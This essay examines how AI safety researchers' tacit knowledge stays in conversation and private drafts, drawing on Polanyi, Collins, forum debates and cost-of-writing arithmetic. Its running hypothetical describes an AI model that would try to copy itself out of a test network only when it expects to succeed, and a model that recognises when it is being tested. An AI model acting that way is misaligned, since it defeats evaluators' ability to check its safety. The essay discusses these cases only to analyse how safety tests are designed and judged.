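# Tacit knowledge in AI safety and how it can be recorded

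## What stays unwritten in AI safety

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses the term broadly to cover technical controls, the procedures of organisations that build AI, and governance standards. AI alignment is the narrower technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems compatible with human values, even in the worst case and under attack.

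Mainstream machine-learning papers show that a system can do something, and a benchmark score is strong evidence of that. Navaie points out that safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even in conditions nobody has tried, and no finite set of tests can settle that. They therefore rely heavily on arguments about how a model might fail, which tests would catch the failure, and which failures deserve the effort. Anyone who wants to judge the field's conclusions needs those arguments, and many of them are hard to find.

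### Where the reasoning appears

Researchers publish some of their reasoning in papers and preprints, and AI companies publish some in system cards, reports that accompany a new model and describe the company's safety tests on it. But the field began outside universities and companies. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the publication Transformer, traces modern alignment work to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago and whose writings drew in many of today's prominent researchers. AI safety researchers still take web forums seriously, which is probably true in few other sciences.

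LessWrong, a general discussion forum, hosts a good deal of this writing. In 2018 its team launched a more selective site, the AI Alignment Forum. According to the site's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, it has 50 to 100 full members, who can post without review and promote other people's work. Everyone else submits a piece for review or posts it on LessWrong, where a member or administrator may promote it. By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. The team chose a forum over a journal or conference because it expected much faster and more comprehensive peer review online, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. The team also wanted researchers to post the kind of informal thoughts they would share with a colleague in the lab or someone at a workshop, according to the 2021 FAQ.

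The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Anyone can open an account and post, though a newcomer's first post does not go straight to the front page. Readers vote on posts and earn karma, a score based on the votes other people give them. The more karma a user has, the more their strong votes count, roughly on a logarithmic scale.

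Podcasts include interviews with researchers and readings of forum posts. *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* has a reading of every post that is curated or reaches 125 karma. One episode is Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a post about which risks policymakers can understand.

The AI safety literature is large but leaves gaps. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts about the field's overall strategy instead of relying on the literature, on the grounds that many ideas and opinions "are not written down anywhere" and are shared only in conversation, such as over lunch at AI labs and coworking spaces. This is an impression rather than a measurement, though it comes from an interviewer who sought out these unwritten views.

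### Polanyi and Collins on tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people hold without stating it. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, started *The Tacit Dimension* from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is that people can recognize a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how.

Polanyi (1966) argued in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that a person who attends to an object relies on many clues that she is not attending to. He called her awareness of the object focal and her awareness of the clues subsidiary. For example, someone who feels his way through the dark with a stick attends to its far end. He relies entirely on the jerks against his palm but no longer notices them as jerks. Turning attention back to the clues can wreck the performance, as when a pianist starts to concentrate on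 her fingers. Skilled people therefore often struggle to explain how they do what they do.

Sometimes a skill can be put into words, but the words don't help people learn it. A cyclist who tips by an angle α has to steer into a curve on the side of the tilt, with a radius proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this. A cyclist can ride perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how he stays up. Polanyi concluded that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, since even a written rule needs someone who knows how to apply it.

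The slogan that we know more than we can tell is ambiguous, though. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* notes that it could mean people cannot tell everything they know at any one time, or that they can never tell some of it. The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he dealt with the ambiguity by dividing tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what prevents people from stating it.

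Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could state but has not. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says it is tacit "for no deep reason". People keep it secret, or they do not realize that someone else needs it, which he calls mismatched saliences. For example, a host might forget to warn a guest that the front door sticks.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle, which a rider cannot describe in words that would let another person ride. This knowledge can still be explained in principle, and Collins suggests that a robot with fast enough reactions might ride by using Polanyi's formula for balancing.

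Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group or a society, and people acquire it by taking part. In *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, Kiesling repeats Collins's example of riding a bicycle in traffic, which requires a sense of what other road users expect and will tolerate. Collins foresees no way to make this knowledge explicit.

The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together. According to Collins, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but it cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable, because that standard is collective. All three kinds also feel the same to a learner, because each is learned by spending time with someone who has it. This is probably why people so readily treat all unwritten knowledge as one thing.

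Collective knowledge also matters in research. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports an argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using a shared judgement, which forms as small, closed groups of experts talk to each other. If this is true of AI safety, a person could read every public post and still not know which ones specialists have stopped believing.

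*Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013) argues that relational knowledge is an "interloper" that should be excluded from the scheme, because the person who holds it knows it explicitly and the person who lacks it is simply ignorant. This seems right about individual minds, but the distinction matters less to someone trying to learn a field from outside, who lacks both what nobody mentioned and what nobody could put into words. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) concentrates on relational knowledge because it shows how unclear the boundary between tacit and explicit is. For AI safety, the useful definition of tacit knowledge is the wide one, which covers any knowledge that a person uses but has not stated, whether or not she could state it.

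### Unwritten arguments, private drafts and judgement

Collins's relational kind is still too coarse for recording what safety researchers know, because it groups together cases that need different work. An unwritten argument is one that its holder can state in conversation but has not put in any public text. Often nobody has written it down at all, but it may also be in a private draft, which the author shares by invitation, usually with comments. Judgement that its holder cannot fully state is a separate case.

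Suppose an AI company reports that, in 1,000 trials, its new model never tried to copy itself out of a simulated office network. Ana, a researcher elsewhere, thinks the result is weak evidence of safety.

The simulated network in the self-copying trials has three machines and no way out, so a model that would copy itself only when it expected to succeed has no reason to try there. The trials can therefore help rule out a reckless model, but they provide almost no evidence about a careful one, and running 10,000 of them would not change that. Ana can explain this over lunch in five minutes. Everyone at her table finds it obvious, so none of them has written it up, and a policy official who reads the company's report never meets the objection. Collins calls this kind of gap mismatched saliences. To close it, Ana, or somebody who interviews her, has to spend an afternoon writing the argument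 down.

Ana also has a nine-page design for a better test, which she wrote last winter and sent to thirty people. One of them, who works at another company, commented that a model might recognise the set-up from its training data. Ana replied, and together they found a fix. All of this is already written down, so telling Ana to write more wouldn't help. She lacks permission to publish it. The commenter's employer may not want the remark made public, one paragraph describes an unreleased model, and Ana half suspects that a detailed design would help a developer train a model to pass the test. Somebody has to ask for consent, cut what can't be published, and decide whether to publish the rest.

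Given the logs of fifty trials, Ana will set aside four in which, she says, the model was treating the situation as a test. Later checks confirm her choices more often than chance would predict. When a new colleague asks what she looks for, she mentions file listings that are a bit too tidy. The colleague then looks for tidy file listings and picks the wrong logs. More time or permission to write wouldn't solve this, and a written guide from Ana might do harm, because she is like Polanyi's cyclist, who can ride but can't fully explain how. The colleague would learn more by sorting the same logs beside her and comparing verdicts, or by studying a few hundred that she has already labelled.

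Somebody should also record how often researchers' intuitions turn out to be right. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* argues that tacit knowledge has to be knowledge as well as tacit, and that it is hard to establish both at once. If nobody has compared a researcher's feel for logs with later findings, it may be no more than confidence.

Some experimental evidence supports studying what experts do rather than what they say about it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes maths-tutoring studies in which language models extracted tacit knowledge from experts' conversations. This material worked better than the knowledge experts had articulated themselves, both for generating responses to students and for training novices. So an outsider can sometimes put into words knowledge that an expert cannot. It is unclear how far this carries over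 to AI safety. A tutor can see fairly soon whether an explanation worked, whereas a researcher who judges a line of work hopeless may wait years to find out whether that judgement was right.

### What "legible" means

A claim is legible when its holder has stated it so that someone without personal access to her can follow it, check it and cite it. Someone who wasn't at lunch can't do any of these with the argument Ana made there. Her draft may be very clear, but a stranger can't open or cite it.

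Dai uses "legible" differently. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to allow an AI system to be deployed while the problem looks unsolved. The definition above is about whether someone has set out their reasoning so that any competent stranger can follow it.

Publication does not guarantee legibility in either sense. The AI Alignment Forum page recommends four series of posts to beginners, starting with *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. One reader commented there that they had taken this advice literally in late 2021 and started with the illustrated version. They found it a confusing introduction, though they later came to see the series as valuable. This is a single case, as the reader also says, but it shows a motivated newcomer getting little from a text that was public and free.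 In *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, Dai lists the problems he has tried to explain over the years and admits to feeling somewhat hopeless about making all of them legible to the people who matter, even with the greatest plausible effort.

Formal papers can be hard to check too. Navaie coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers against yes-or-no markers, and only one met the marker for transparency and disclosure.

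A legible argument can also be wrong. Suppose Ana publishes her objection, which assumes that the simulated network had three machines and no outside connection. A reader checks the company's report and finds that it had three hundred machines and a working internet connection, so her argument fails. A stranger could find the mistake because the argument was legible. Her verdicts on the logs may well be correct, but no stranger can examine the reasoning behind them.

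Navaie makes a similar distinction in proposing a code of practice for safety research. The code aims to make claims auditable but does not certify that any system is safe. Someone still has to audit the claims, and none of the ten papers in the pilot sample cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external red-team study (in which outsiders attack a system to find its faults) of its central claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie coded it alone; the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of independent verification runs from zero to 27.8%. Nine of the ten papers did include a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk.

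## How discussion moves into private drafts and conversation

In 2019 Wei Dai went to a research retreat with many AI alignment researchers. He found that the vast majority of them didn't participate in LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, or participated much less than he would have liked. He described this in *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, but the explanations he offered were guesses because he hadn't had a chance to ask the researchers why.

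Dai had already come across some of the missing discussion. In *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, also from 2019, he wrote that people sometimes invited him to comment on draft articles about AI safety. These drafts quickly filled up with comments, often about ten times as many as a typical Alignment Forum post had, and some commenters almost never wrote in public. Some comments only pointed out typos, but Dai thought there was still plenty of substance. This was his impression, and he didn't publish a count. He also saw only the drafts people chose to show him, which may have been livelier than most.

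### From a talk to a published text

Suppose Ana first presents her design for a better self-copying test in a talk at a retreat. The design adds an exit to the simulated network, so that a careful model has some reason to try to leave. Over dinner, someone asks whether the model would be suspicious of an exit that is so easy to spot. Ana changes the design that evening, and nobody writes down the first version or why she dropped it.

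Back at work she writes her nine pages and invites thirty people to comment. Several of them heard the talk, so she doesn't explain why a network without an exit makes a poor test. A week later there are 140 comments in the margins. The longest thread is about a sentence on page four, which says that each trial should give the model one chance to escape. A colleague, Ben, objects that a patient model would let the first chance go by in case it was a trap. Ana replies that the model remembers nothing from one trial to the next, so it gains nothing by waiting. Ben answers that it could still wait for a later chance within a long trial, and they never settle it.

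Ana eventually gets permission to publish a five-page version. She leaves out Ben's thread because she thinks he is wrong and explaining why would take a page. Dai gave the same two reasons, disagreement and length, for so many comments never reaching the final document. A student who reads the five pages and thinks of Ben's objection can't tell whether Ana overlooked it or had an answer. A rule that researchers must publish their work would not have preserved the objection, because Ana did publish.

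Dai wrote that many private drafts come out much later or never. He had joined the discussion of a couple of important drafts only because he heard about them by accident and asked for an invitation. Both were still unpublished when he wrote.

### What a private channel supplies

People who answered Dai's question in *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs* gave several explanations, one being that authors can choose their critics. Thrasymachus, a user who prefers private drafts, said he usually knows who can improve a piece, so showing it to everyone would lower the average quality of the feedback. He also said that when he sends someone a draft, he implicitly promises to take their criticism seriously, a promise he doesn't make to everyone who comments on a public post. Another user thought people comment more readily when they feel the author has asked them in particular.

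Small groups also find it easier to trust each other. The user habryka, who helps run LessWrong, argued that more collaborative kinds of conversation need more trust, and that a group usually ends up close to the level its least trusting pair can support. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so six people in a draft make 15 pairs, while sixty people under a public post make 1,770, and a few wary pairs could put everyone on guard. This is a rule of thumb. Habryka thought a forum could soften the effect by giving more weight to the votes of members whom others trust.

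Shared documents also help by placing each comment beside the line it is about. Raemon, another member of the LessWrong team, suspected that this helps people keep track of a discussion, much as people using a memory palace remember a list by imagining each item in its own place. Readers can also suggest new wording within the draft, so revision happens alongside the discussion. A blogger has to set aside time to turn comments into a new version, and may feel odd about posting a second draft of something that already looked final.

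Readers who know an author also need fewer explanations. Lukas Gloor said that when he writes for people who know him well, he can say that AIs might take some complicated series of actions without anyone concluding that he has weirdly confident views about the future. In public, he would want to qualify the remark. The time this polishing takes and the fear of being wrong publicly are further reasons to keep writing in private drafts.

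Private messages can speed up a discussion. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was arguing with a user called TurnTrout in the comments on a post about impact measures, which are ways of penalising an AI system for large side effects, when they switched to private messages. In *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, Shah estimated that they reached a shared understanding about five times faster than they would have with the usual long comments.

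When asked which features had made the difference, he mainly credited the quick replies. Privacy and the chat format helped somewhat, he said, and the absence of other people talking didn't help at all. He explained that people expect replies in public comments to have some depth and give reasons. In the chat, he could make a bare claim that only TurnTrout had to understand, and explain it only if they disagreed about it. If two people disagree about only two steps of a ten-step argument, they can skip explaining the other eight.

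The fivefold figure is one person's estimate from one conversation that nobody timed, so it's weak evidence about how much faster private discussion usually is. It also leaves out the time later readers need to follow the argument. Shah called the conversation uniquely bad for bringing new people in, and he wasn't sure he would understand it himself if he reread it in two months. He later posted a distillation, a rewritten version that is easier to understand. One commenter pointed out that people typically don't post their chat transcripts, so others can't ask questions or spot errors that both sides are making.

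People who agree quickly may also be agreeing on a mistake. Another participant in the thread warned that when you are confused, it is very easy to be convincing in conversation, even to yourself, and much harder in writing.

### Thurston on talk and papers in mathematics

Mathematicians have noticed a similar gap between talk and text. Thurston wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that after somebody proves a significant theorem, one specialist can often explain the solution to another in minutes. Explaining it to a room of specialists takes an hour's talk, and the same specialists need a few hours or perhaps days to read and understand the 15- or 20-page paper.

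Thurston's explanation is that two people in a room can use gestures, drawings and even sound effects, and can concentrate on whatever the listener finds hard. Lecturers are more formal and often stick to an outline. People writing papers translate their ideas into symbols and logic, which readers then try to translate back. Shah and TurnTrout only typed to each other and still found this much faster than public comments, which suggests that quick replies help a good deal even without gestures.

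The speed depends on shared background, though. At a workshop at Bowdoin in 1980, Thurston presented a long proof to mathematicians from several subfields. He could explain some parts to the topologists in two minutes, but the analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to understand. For other parts it was the other way round, and many parts would have taken anyone there at least an hour to grasp. A safety researcher who explains an argument to a government official will probably get little of the fivefold gain that Shah had with a fellow specialist.

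As a graduate student, Thurston learned that his field's knowledge was not mainly in its papers. Specialists relied on some results with no known written source and generally knew that certain published theorems were false. When he doubted something, he could ask around, and people would give him a proof or send him to someone who had one. He thought fields differed a good deal in how closely their documents reflect the way people think. Documents rarely do so in geometry but come much closer in some more algebraic areas.

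Thurston saw in his own career what happens when only the papers are available. He began with foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems and wrote them up in what he called a formidable style, with little background. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising others to stay away, although many interesting questions remained. Thurston thought this was partly because newcomers found the papers too hard to learn from, and partly because other mathematicians feared he would leave no theorems for them to take credit for.

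He took a different approach with his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, writing course notes in which he tried to convey his real thoughts. He mailed them to a list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers called the notes inspiring, but typically added that their seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section. He also gave many talks and explained the details in person to the few who were ready for them. Years later, quite a few mathematicians had a working understanding of the subject. It's hard to say how much of this came from the notes, but they reached many people who had no chance of a private explanation.

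*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget that he was defending his own work. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had complained that he never fully published the proof of one of his main results.

In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn agreed that papers are a poor way to introduce a subject. But they called papers "the whetstones which give the final edge to mastery", and said that mathematicians also use rigorous papers to determine what is reliable. This seems right, and written arguments matter more in fields without proofs. A mathematician who hears an idea in conversation can later test it by trying to write out a proof, but a safety researcher who hears why a line of work is hopeless usually has no comparable check, so a written argument that strangers can criticize is more useful to her.

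### The case for refining work in private

Thrasymachus also defended private drafts as good for the whole field. In *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs* he proposed a division of labour in which a small network refines early work while the stakes are low, and the author then publishes the result and stakes their reputation on its value. Readers who can't catch mistakes themselves get a text with fewer of them. If the network was an echo chamber and missed an important objection, critics can raise it in public against the best version of the argument. Thrasymachus wanted this public debate to be more adversarial than the drafting.

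He worried more about capable people who can't get into a network than about wasted comments. A commenter can adapt a private remark into a public one, and can stop commenting for authors who keep ignoring the advice. To help outsiders get in, he suggested that members look for good work by them. If Alice sees Bob make good remarks in public, she may show him her next draft.

Another participant replied that in practice people don't repost their private comments, and that reminding them wouldn't change their incentives. Reposting takes extra work, and the commenter has already told the author, who is often the person they most wanted to reach. The same participant said that people generally don't watch for outsiders either. Neither side offered figures.

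Even after Dai gained access to private drafts, he feared that if he made a dumb comment, or failed to make a good one, authors would stop inviting him and he would miss many good arguments. This made drafts more stressful for him than public threads, the opposite of what many others reported. Shah had felt this too, though not strongly or often. Raemon said that Dai's account had changed his mind about how safe private documents feel, at least for commenters who don't already know the group.

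The division of labour is a good reason to draft in private, but not to keep the comments private once the text is out. Ana could ask Ben whether she may post their thread below the published version, which would take her a few minutes. Raemon thought the main thing Google Docs lacked was a button to publish a document's comments along with the text.

A public thread can also reach people no author would think to invite. Reducing Suffering's *Why I Prefer Public Conversations* ranks this first among the reasons to hold non-sensitive discussions publicly. When the online forum Felicifia asked people how they found it, more than half of those who answered said they stumbled on it through Google.

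### Where the talk happens now

Since 2019, much of this discussion has come to take place in permanent shared offices. The research centre Constellation runs one in Berkeley, California. According to its job advertisement *Events Coordinator*, the centre hosts over 200 people a week from dozens of AI safety organisations, and hundreds of other researchers come for shorter visits. The coordinator arranges weekly research talks, lunch discussions and retreats, and sends announcements to the community on the messaging service Slack. The advertisement contrasts the centre with a conference, because people who share an office can continue a conversation for months.

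Someone who works in such a place may feel little need to write for strangers. Transformer reports that David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in traditional machine-learning venues. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

AI companies have their own internal channels. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, an engineer who left the company in 2025 recalls that everything ran on Slack and he received about ten emails in roughly a year. The company had several Slack workspaces with different permissions, so even a colleague could not necessarily read a given discussion. He also wrote that OpenAI had not published most of its safety work and should do more to publish it. He had worked on a coding product, so his account comes from outside the safety teams.

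Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaks to the staff for an hour every two weeks from a three- or four-page document, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amodei says he can be "unfiltered" there, whereas public statements often call for defensive language. Employees also share what they are thinking about in personal Slack channels called notebooks, which are open to colleagues, according to Digital Today. The company's head of growth encourages people to argue with Amodei on Slack.

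An argument in one of these notebooks is recorded for some 2,500 colleagues, but nobody else can read it. Little of the internal writing seems to leak. In *Dario's big leak*, Heath (March 2026) could find only two leaks of Amodei's long messages to staff. These accounts mostly concern company strategy, so they don't show how much of Anthropic's safety reasoning stays inside the company.

Some of the talk does reach the public second-hand. *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects the impressions of anonymous practitioners, including one person's sense of how many people at Constellation now make information security a top priority. Another practitioner discussed scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Several large groups had recently published papers on it, but this person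 had also heard rumours of unpublished failed experiments, which made progress harder to judge.

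## What writing costs and who gains from it

A researcher who explains an argument over lunch and never writes it up may be using her time sensibly. In *Meta-tations on Moderation*, Raemon (2018) worried that discussion in the community around LessWrong was happening in private by default. People had to network their way into social circles to keep up, and writers couldn't assume that readers knew the concepts that more advanced ideas build on. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the community systematically overestimates the benefits of public discussion and underestimates its drawbacks.

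### Christiano's case for talking

Explaining something in conversation takes two people's time, so it uses twice as many person-hours as reading. But the explainer can adapt to the listener, who can also ask questions. Christiano guessed that this makes conversation about twice as efficient as static text, which roughly offsets the extra time.

Another commenter, John Maxwell, objected that the saving from text depends on the number of readers. He thought LessWrong had more silent readers than people realised, since an obscure poll of his had drawn over 100 votes from logged-in users. Christiano answered that his factor of two already assumed infinitely many readers. A text can remove only the explainer's half of the hours, however many people read it.

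He still saw several reasons to write. Explainers often get nothing in return for a private talk, so many talks never happen. Discussions sometimes produce notes or transcripts that are easy to share. Text also suits cases where the explainer's time is worth much more than the listener's. Public discussion builds consensus and enforces norms, which he thought mattered more in practice than passing on information. But he expected getting better at one-to-one explanation to help more than improving forums. He added that he didn't mean any of this to excuse the lack of good public explanations of much of his own research.

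### Counting the hours

Christiano gave no formula, so what follows is a reconstruction with invented numbers and not his own model. Suppose Ana can explain an argument to one colleague in t hours, and n people want to understand it. An hour of her time is worth k hours of a listener's. Each conversation then costs t hours for the listener and the equivalent of kt for Ana, so the total, in listener-hours, is

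cost of talking = nt(k + 1)

If she writes the argument up instead, she spends W hours once. Each reader needs 2t hours, because text is half as efficient as talk:

cost of writing = kW + 2nt

Writing takes less time than conversations, weighted by what each person's time is worth, once n exceeds kW / (t(k − 1)). Suppose a conversation takes half an hour and the write-up takes 20 hours. If Ana's time is worth the same as everyone else's (k = 1), writing never saves time. With 100 people, the conversations would take 100 hours between Ana and the listeners. Reading would also take 100 hours, and Ana would spend another 20 hours writing. If her time is worth five times as much, the two methods break even at 50 readers, when each takes the equivalent of 150 hours of a listener's time.

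Now suppose Ana writes so well that people can read the piece in half an hour, the same time they would have spent listening to her. Then only her own time differs between the two options. Writing the piece takes her 20 hours and each conversation takes half an hour, so writing breaks even at 40 readers, whatever her time is worth.

The table gives the smallest number of readers at which writing costs no more than talking, for a 20-hour write-up and a half-hour conversation.

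| Value of the explainer's time (k) | Reading takes 1 hour | Reading takes 45 minutes | Reading takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 54 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| 10 | 45 | 43 | 40 |

The result at k = 1 is fragile. If good writing cuts the reading time by just a quarter, "never" becomes 80 readers.

The factor of two could also be too low. If reading took five times as long as listening, in line with Shah's estimate for private chat, the break-even at k = 5 would rise from 50 readers to 200. Using Thurston's comparison of talk and papers among specialists would raise it further.

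### Reading time as something authors can change

Christiano counts the reader's time as more or less fixed. Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, an essay in the online journal Distill, say the author can reduce it by working harder. They describe a trade-off between the energy put into explaining an idea and the energy needed to understand it. The author only has to explain the idea once, while every reader has to make the effort to understand it. Research debt builds up when authors skip the work of explaining.

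The debt grows with the size of the field. If N researchers are all trying to understand each other, each writes one explanation and reads N − 1. Each person's effort is therefore roughly a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining their own work and b is the effort of understanding one colleague's. Beyond some size nobody can keep up, so people specialise and the field fragments. Lowering b lets a larger group keep up with each other's work.

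Ana can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop polishing. With k = 5, an hour of her time is worth five listener-hours. If she has 50 readers, she should spend another hour only if it saves each of them more than six minutes. With 1,000 readers, the threshold falls to 18 seconds. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so one second saved for each would add up to nearly 28 hours.

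Christiano agreed that a really great explanation can save time overall, but he thought very little public discussion meets that standard. Olah and Carter would probably agree about most writing, since they complain that people take mediocre explanations of research for granted. They also warn that a good explanation can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, because refining an idea often means transforming it. If Ana's piece took 200 hours instead of 20, the threshold would rise from 40 readers to 400, and many specialised arguments may never have that many.

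Somebody else could do the writing. Christiano thought it would be better for people with valuable time to explain their ideas one-to-one to specialised explainers, who would then broadcast them, though he said the community wasn't good at this. In the worked example, suppose an explainer whose time is worth the same as a listener's spends five hours with Ana and then writes for 20. With k = 5, their meetings take up time worth 30 listener-hours and the writing takes another 20, so the break-even point falls from 50 readers to 25.

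This depends on finding an explainer who can do the job after five hours. *Research Debt* rules out handing the work to less skilled non-experts, because explaining an idea well takes as much creativity and deep understanding as finding a new one. A junior researcher who already works on the same problem seems a better candidate than a professional writer who is new to it.

### What the count of hours leaves out

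The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that even if Christiano's estimates were complete and right, people should still discuss things publicly by default. He pointed out that the explainer's time is usually worth more than the listener's, perhaps much more. He then listed benefits that a count of hours leaves out, and others in the thread expanded on several of them.

The most important benefit of a public text is probably that people can correct a mistake for everyone at once. If Ana has explained her argument to 30 people and the thirty-first finds a flaw in it, she has to track down the first 30 to tell them. Wei Dai thought that very few people would bother, partly because of unconscious worries about status, and that people thinking about the topic would end up with diverging beliefs. Ana may also fail to see that the objection is right, in which case nobody warns the earlier listeners,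 whereas readers of a public thread can judge the objection for themselves.

Dai also doubted that talking is twice as efficient as writing. In conversation he often feels he has no time to digest an idea, because the other person is waiting for him to nod before moving on. He often nods anyway and plans to work it out later, which wastes the chance to ask questions. People can read a text when they need it and as slowly as they like. Christiano replied that this has little to do with whether a discussion is public, since two people can also write to each other by email. Private email answers Dai's complaint about pace but does not solve the problem of corrections.

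Others cared more about who gets to hear an idea. A user named ESRogs said that some people have much better things to say than others, and that if he had to learn everything through conversation, he could learn only from people he could meet. He called this something like a crux for him, meaning that changing his mind about it would change his conclusion. Mowshowitz said that when people teach something only in private, he often won't know it exists.

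Christiano imagined that listeners would compensate explainers in some other way. A well-connected colleague can do that by commenting on Ana's next draft, but a student in another country has little to offer and may not know whom to ask. The strongest reply to Christiano seems to be that the formula compares two ways of reaching the same n people, when most strangers would get no explanation at all without a text.

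Writing also helps the writer. A user called alkjash named this as his main disagreement with Christiano, and suggested that writing their thoughts down might be the biggest easy improvement most people could make to their thinking. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, says in *Learning By Writing* that he organises his learning around writing. But this is mainly an argument for writing, and Ana can get much of the benefit from a private draft, without the separate drawbacks of publishing.

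### Why the author may lose when the field gains

alkjash thought that once people have written something down, editing it for the public takes comparatively little effort. Lukas Gloor's experience was different. In *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, he estimated that polishing a comment for a public forum takes him three to five times longer, which often removes his motivation to comment at all. He was describing his own comments and not full articles. If the same ratio held for Ana, notes that took her five hours would need 15 to 25 hours in a form fit for strangers. She would have learned most of what writing could teach her by the end of the first five.

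Suppose 15 colleagues each want Ana to explain the argument. Talking to each of them for half an hour would take her seven and a half hours. If she instead spends 20 hours on a write-up for them, she spends twelve and a half hours more. Each colleague also spends an extra half hour, because reading the write-up takes an hour.

But 200 people she will never meet also read it. If each spends one hour reading instead of four hours working out the argument alone, together they save 600 hours. Even if an hour of Ana's time counts as five of theirs, she and her colleagues spend only the equivalent of 70 extra listener-hours, so the field saves 530 hours overall. Ana gains none of that time unless some of the 200 later help her or mention her work to someone who does.

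In his Reducing Suffering essay on public conversations, Brian Tomasik calls them a public good with positive externalities, meaning they benefit people who take no part in the decision to publish. Authors left to themselves tend to produce too little of such a good. Tomasik also quotes Yudkowsky, who usually declines to correspond with one person because it takes as much effort as talking to thousands. That policy makes sense for someone with thousands of readers and a full inbox, but a less famous researcher who gets few questions saves almost no effort by writing.

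Tomasik also warns that a poor article can harm the field by taking attention from a better one, since anyone reading Ana's piece is not reading something else. He therefore advises people to hesitate less over writing up new ideas than over rewriting existing ones, and to make sure that another introduction to a familiar topic is better than those already available. This advice is in tension with *Research Debt*, which argues for more rewriting. Still, Tomasik's warning hardly applies to an argument nobody has written down, because although specialists may find it stale, there is no published version for a new one to compete with.

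Authors may also find the work unpleasant. In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Karnofsky described writing about important topics as "hard, taxing, exhausting and a bit of a mental health gauntlet".

### Karnofsky's experience of openness

Karnofsky's experience is useful because he started as an enthusiast for openness. In 2007 he accused large foundations of astonishing arrogance for keeping their data and reasoning confidential. He believed then that useful knowledge was widespread and nobody could predict who had it, so the best way to reach the truth was to publish detailed views and invite everyone to respond.

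By 2017 he had changed his mind considerably. His organisations had put great effort into publishing their reasoning for nearly a decade, but he struggled to think of cases where a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new consideration and changed their views. They received a lot of valuable criticism, but it came from a fairly small number of people who followed the work closely, knew the subject well and usually had some relationship with the staff. Comments from others tended to be reasonable but familiar, or hard to make sense of. He acknowledged that these outsiders might sometimes have been right and his organisations unable to learn from them.

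Writing had meanwhile come to take more time. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that he had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why AI risk deserved philanthropists' money, and that many other people had also spent time on them. The posts gave only a broad outline of reasoning that rested on many long conversations with experts. If an hour's conversation could have covered the same outline, the posts would break even at 88 readers with k = 5, counting only his own hours. A prominent funder can surely find that many, so by this count the posts were worth writing even if strangers' comments added nothing.

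Open Philanthropy stopped writing in detail about every grant, though it still did so for many. It had also separated its internal and public documents. Programme officers used to write one document that both recommended a grant to colleagues and explained it to outsiders. Under the new process, other staff wrote the public version, which freed the officers for their main work but added another layer of staff. The public version also no longer helped the organisation track its own thinking. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* recalls that the organisation once published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but that as it grew, "that kind of radical transparency didn't scale well".

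In 2017, Karnofsky gave further reasons for caution. People sometimes quoted his organisation in bad faith, and many readers never revised the first impression they got from such quotes. Careless public statements could also damage relationships with the people who gave the best criticism. He acknowledged a less flattering explanation, that he had valued openness when he was an outsider who needed information and valued it less once he could get it privately. He thought this was partly true but not the main reason. Some authors also hold back work for a separate reason, that the information itself could be dangerous.

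One commenter objected that Karnofsky's way of counting missed a benefit of openness. A stranger might read the published reasoning, become interested, learn the subject and get to know the staff. By the time she offers an important criticism, she counts as an insider, so her criticism isn't counted as a benefit of public writing. Karnofsky agreed that this sometimes happens, and had listed it among his reasons for continuing to publish. But he replied that it justifies sharing enough to interest the right people, which takes far less work than explaining every decision.

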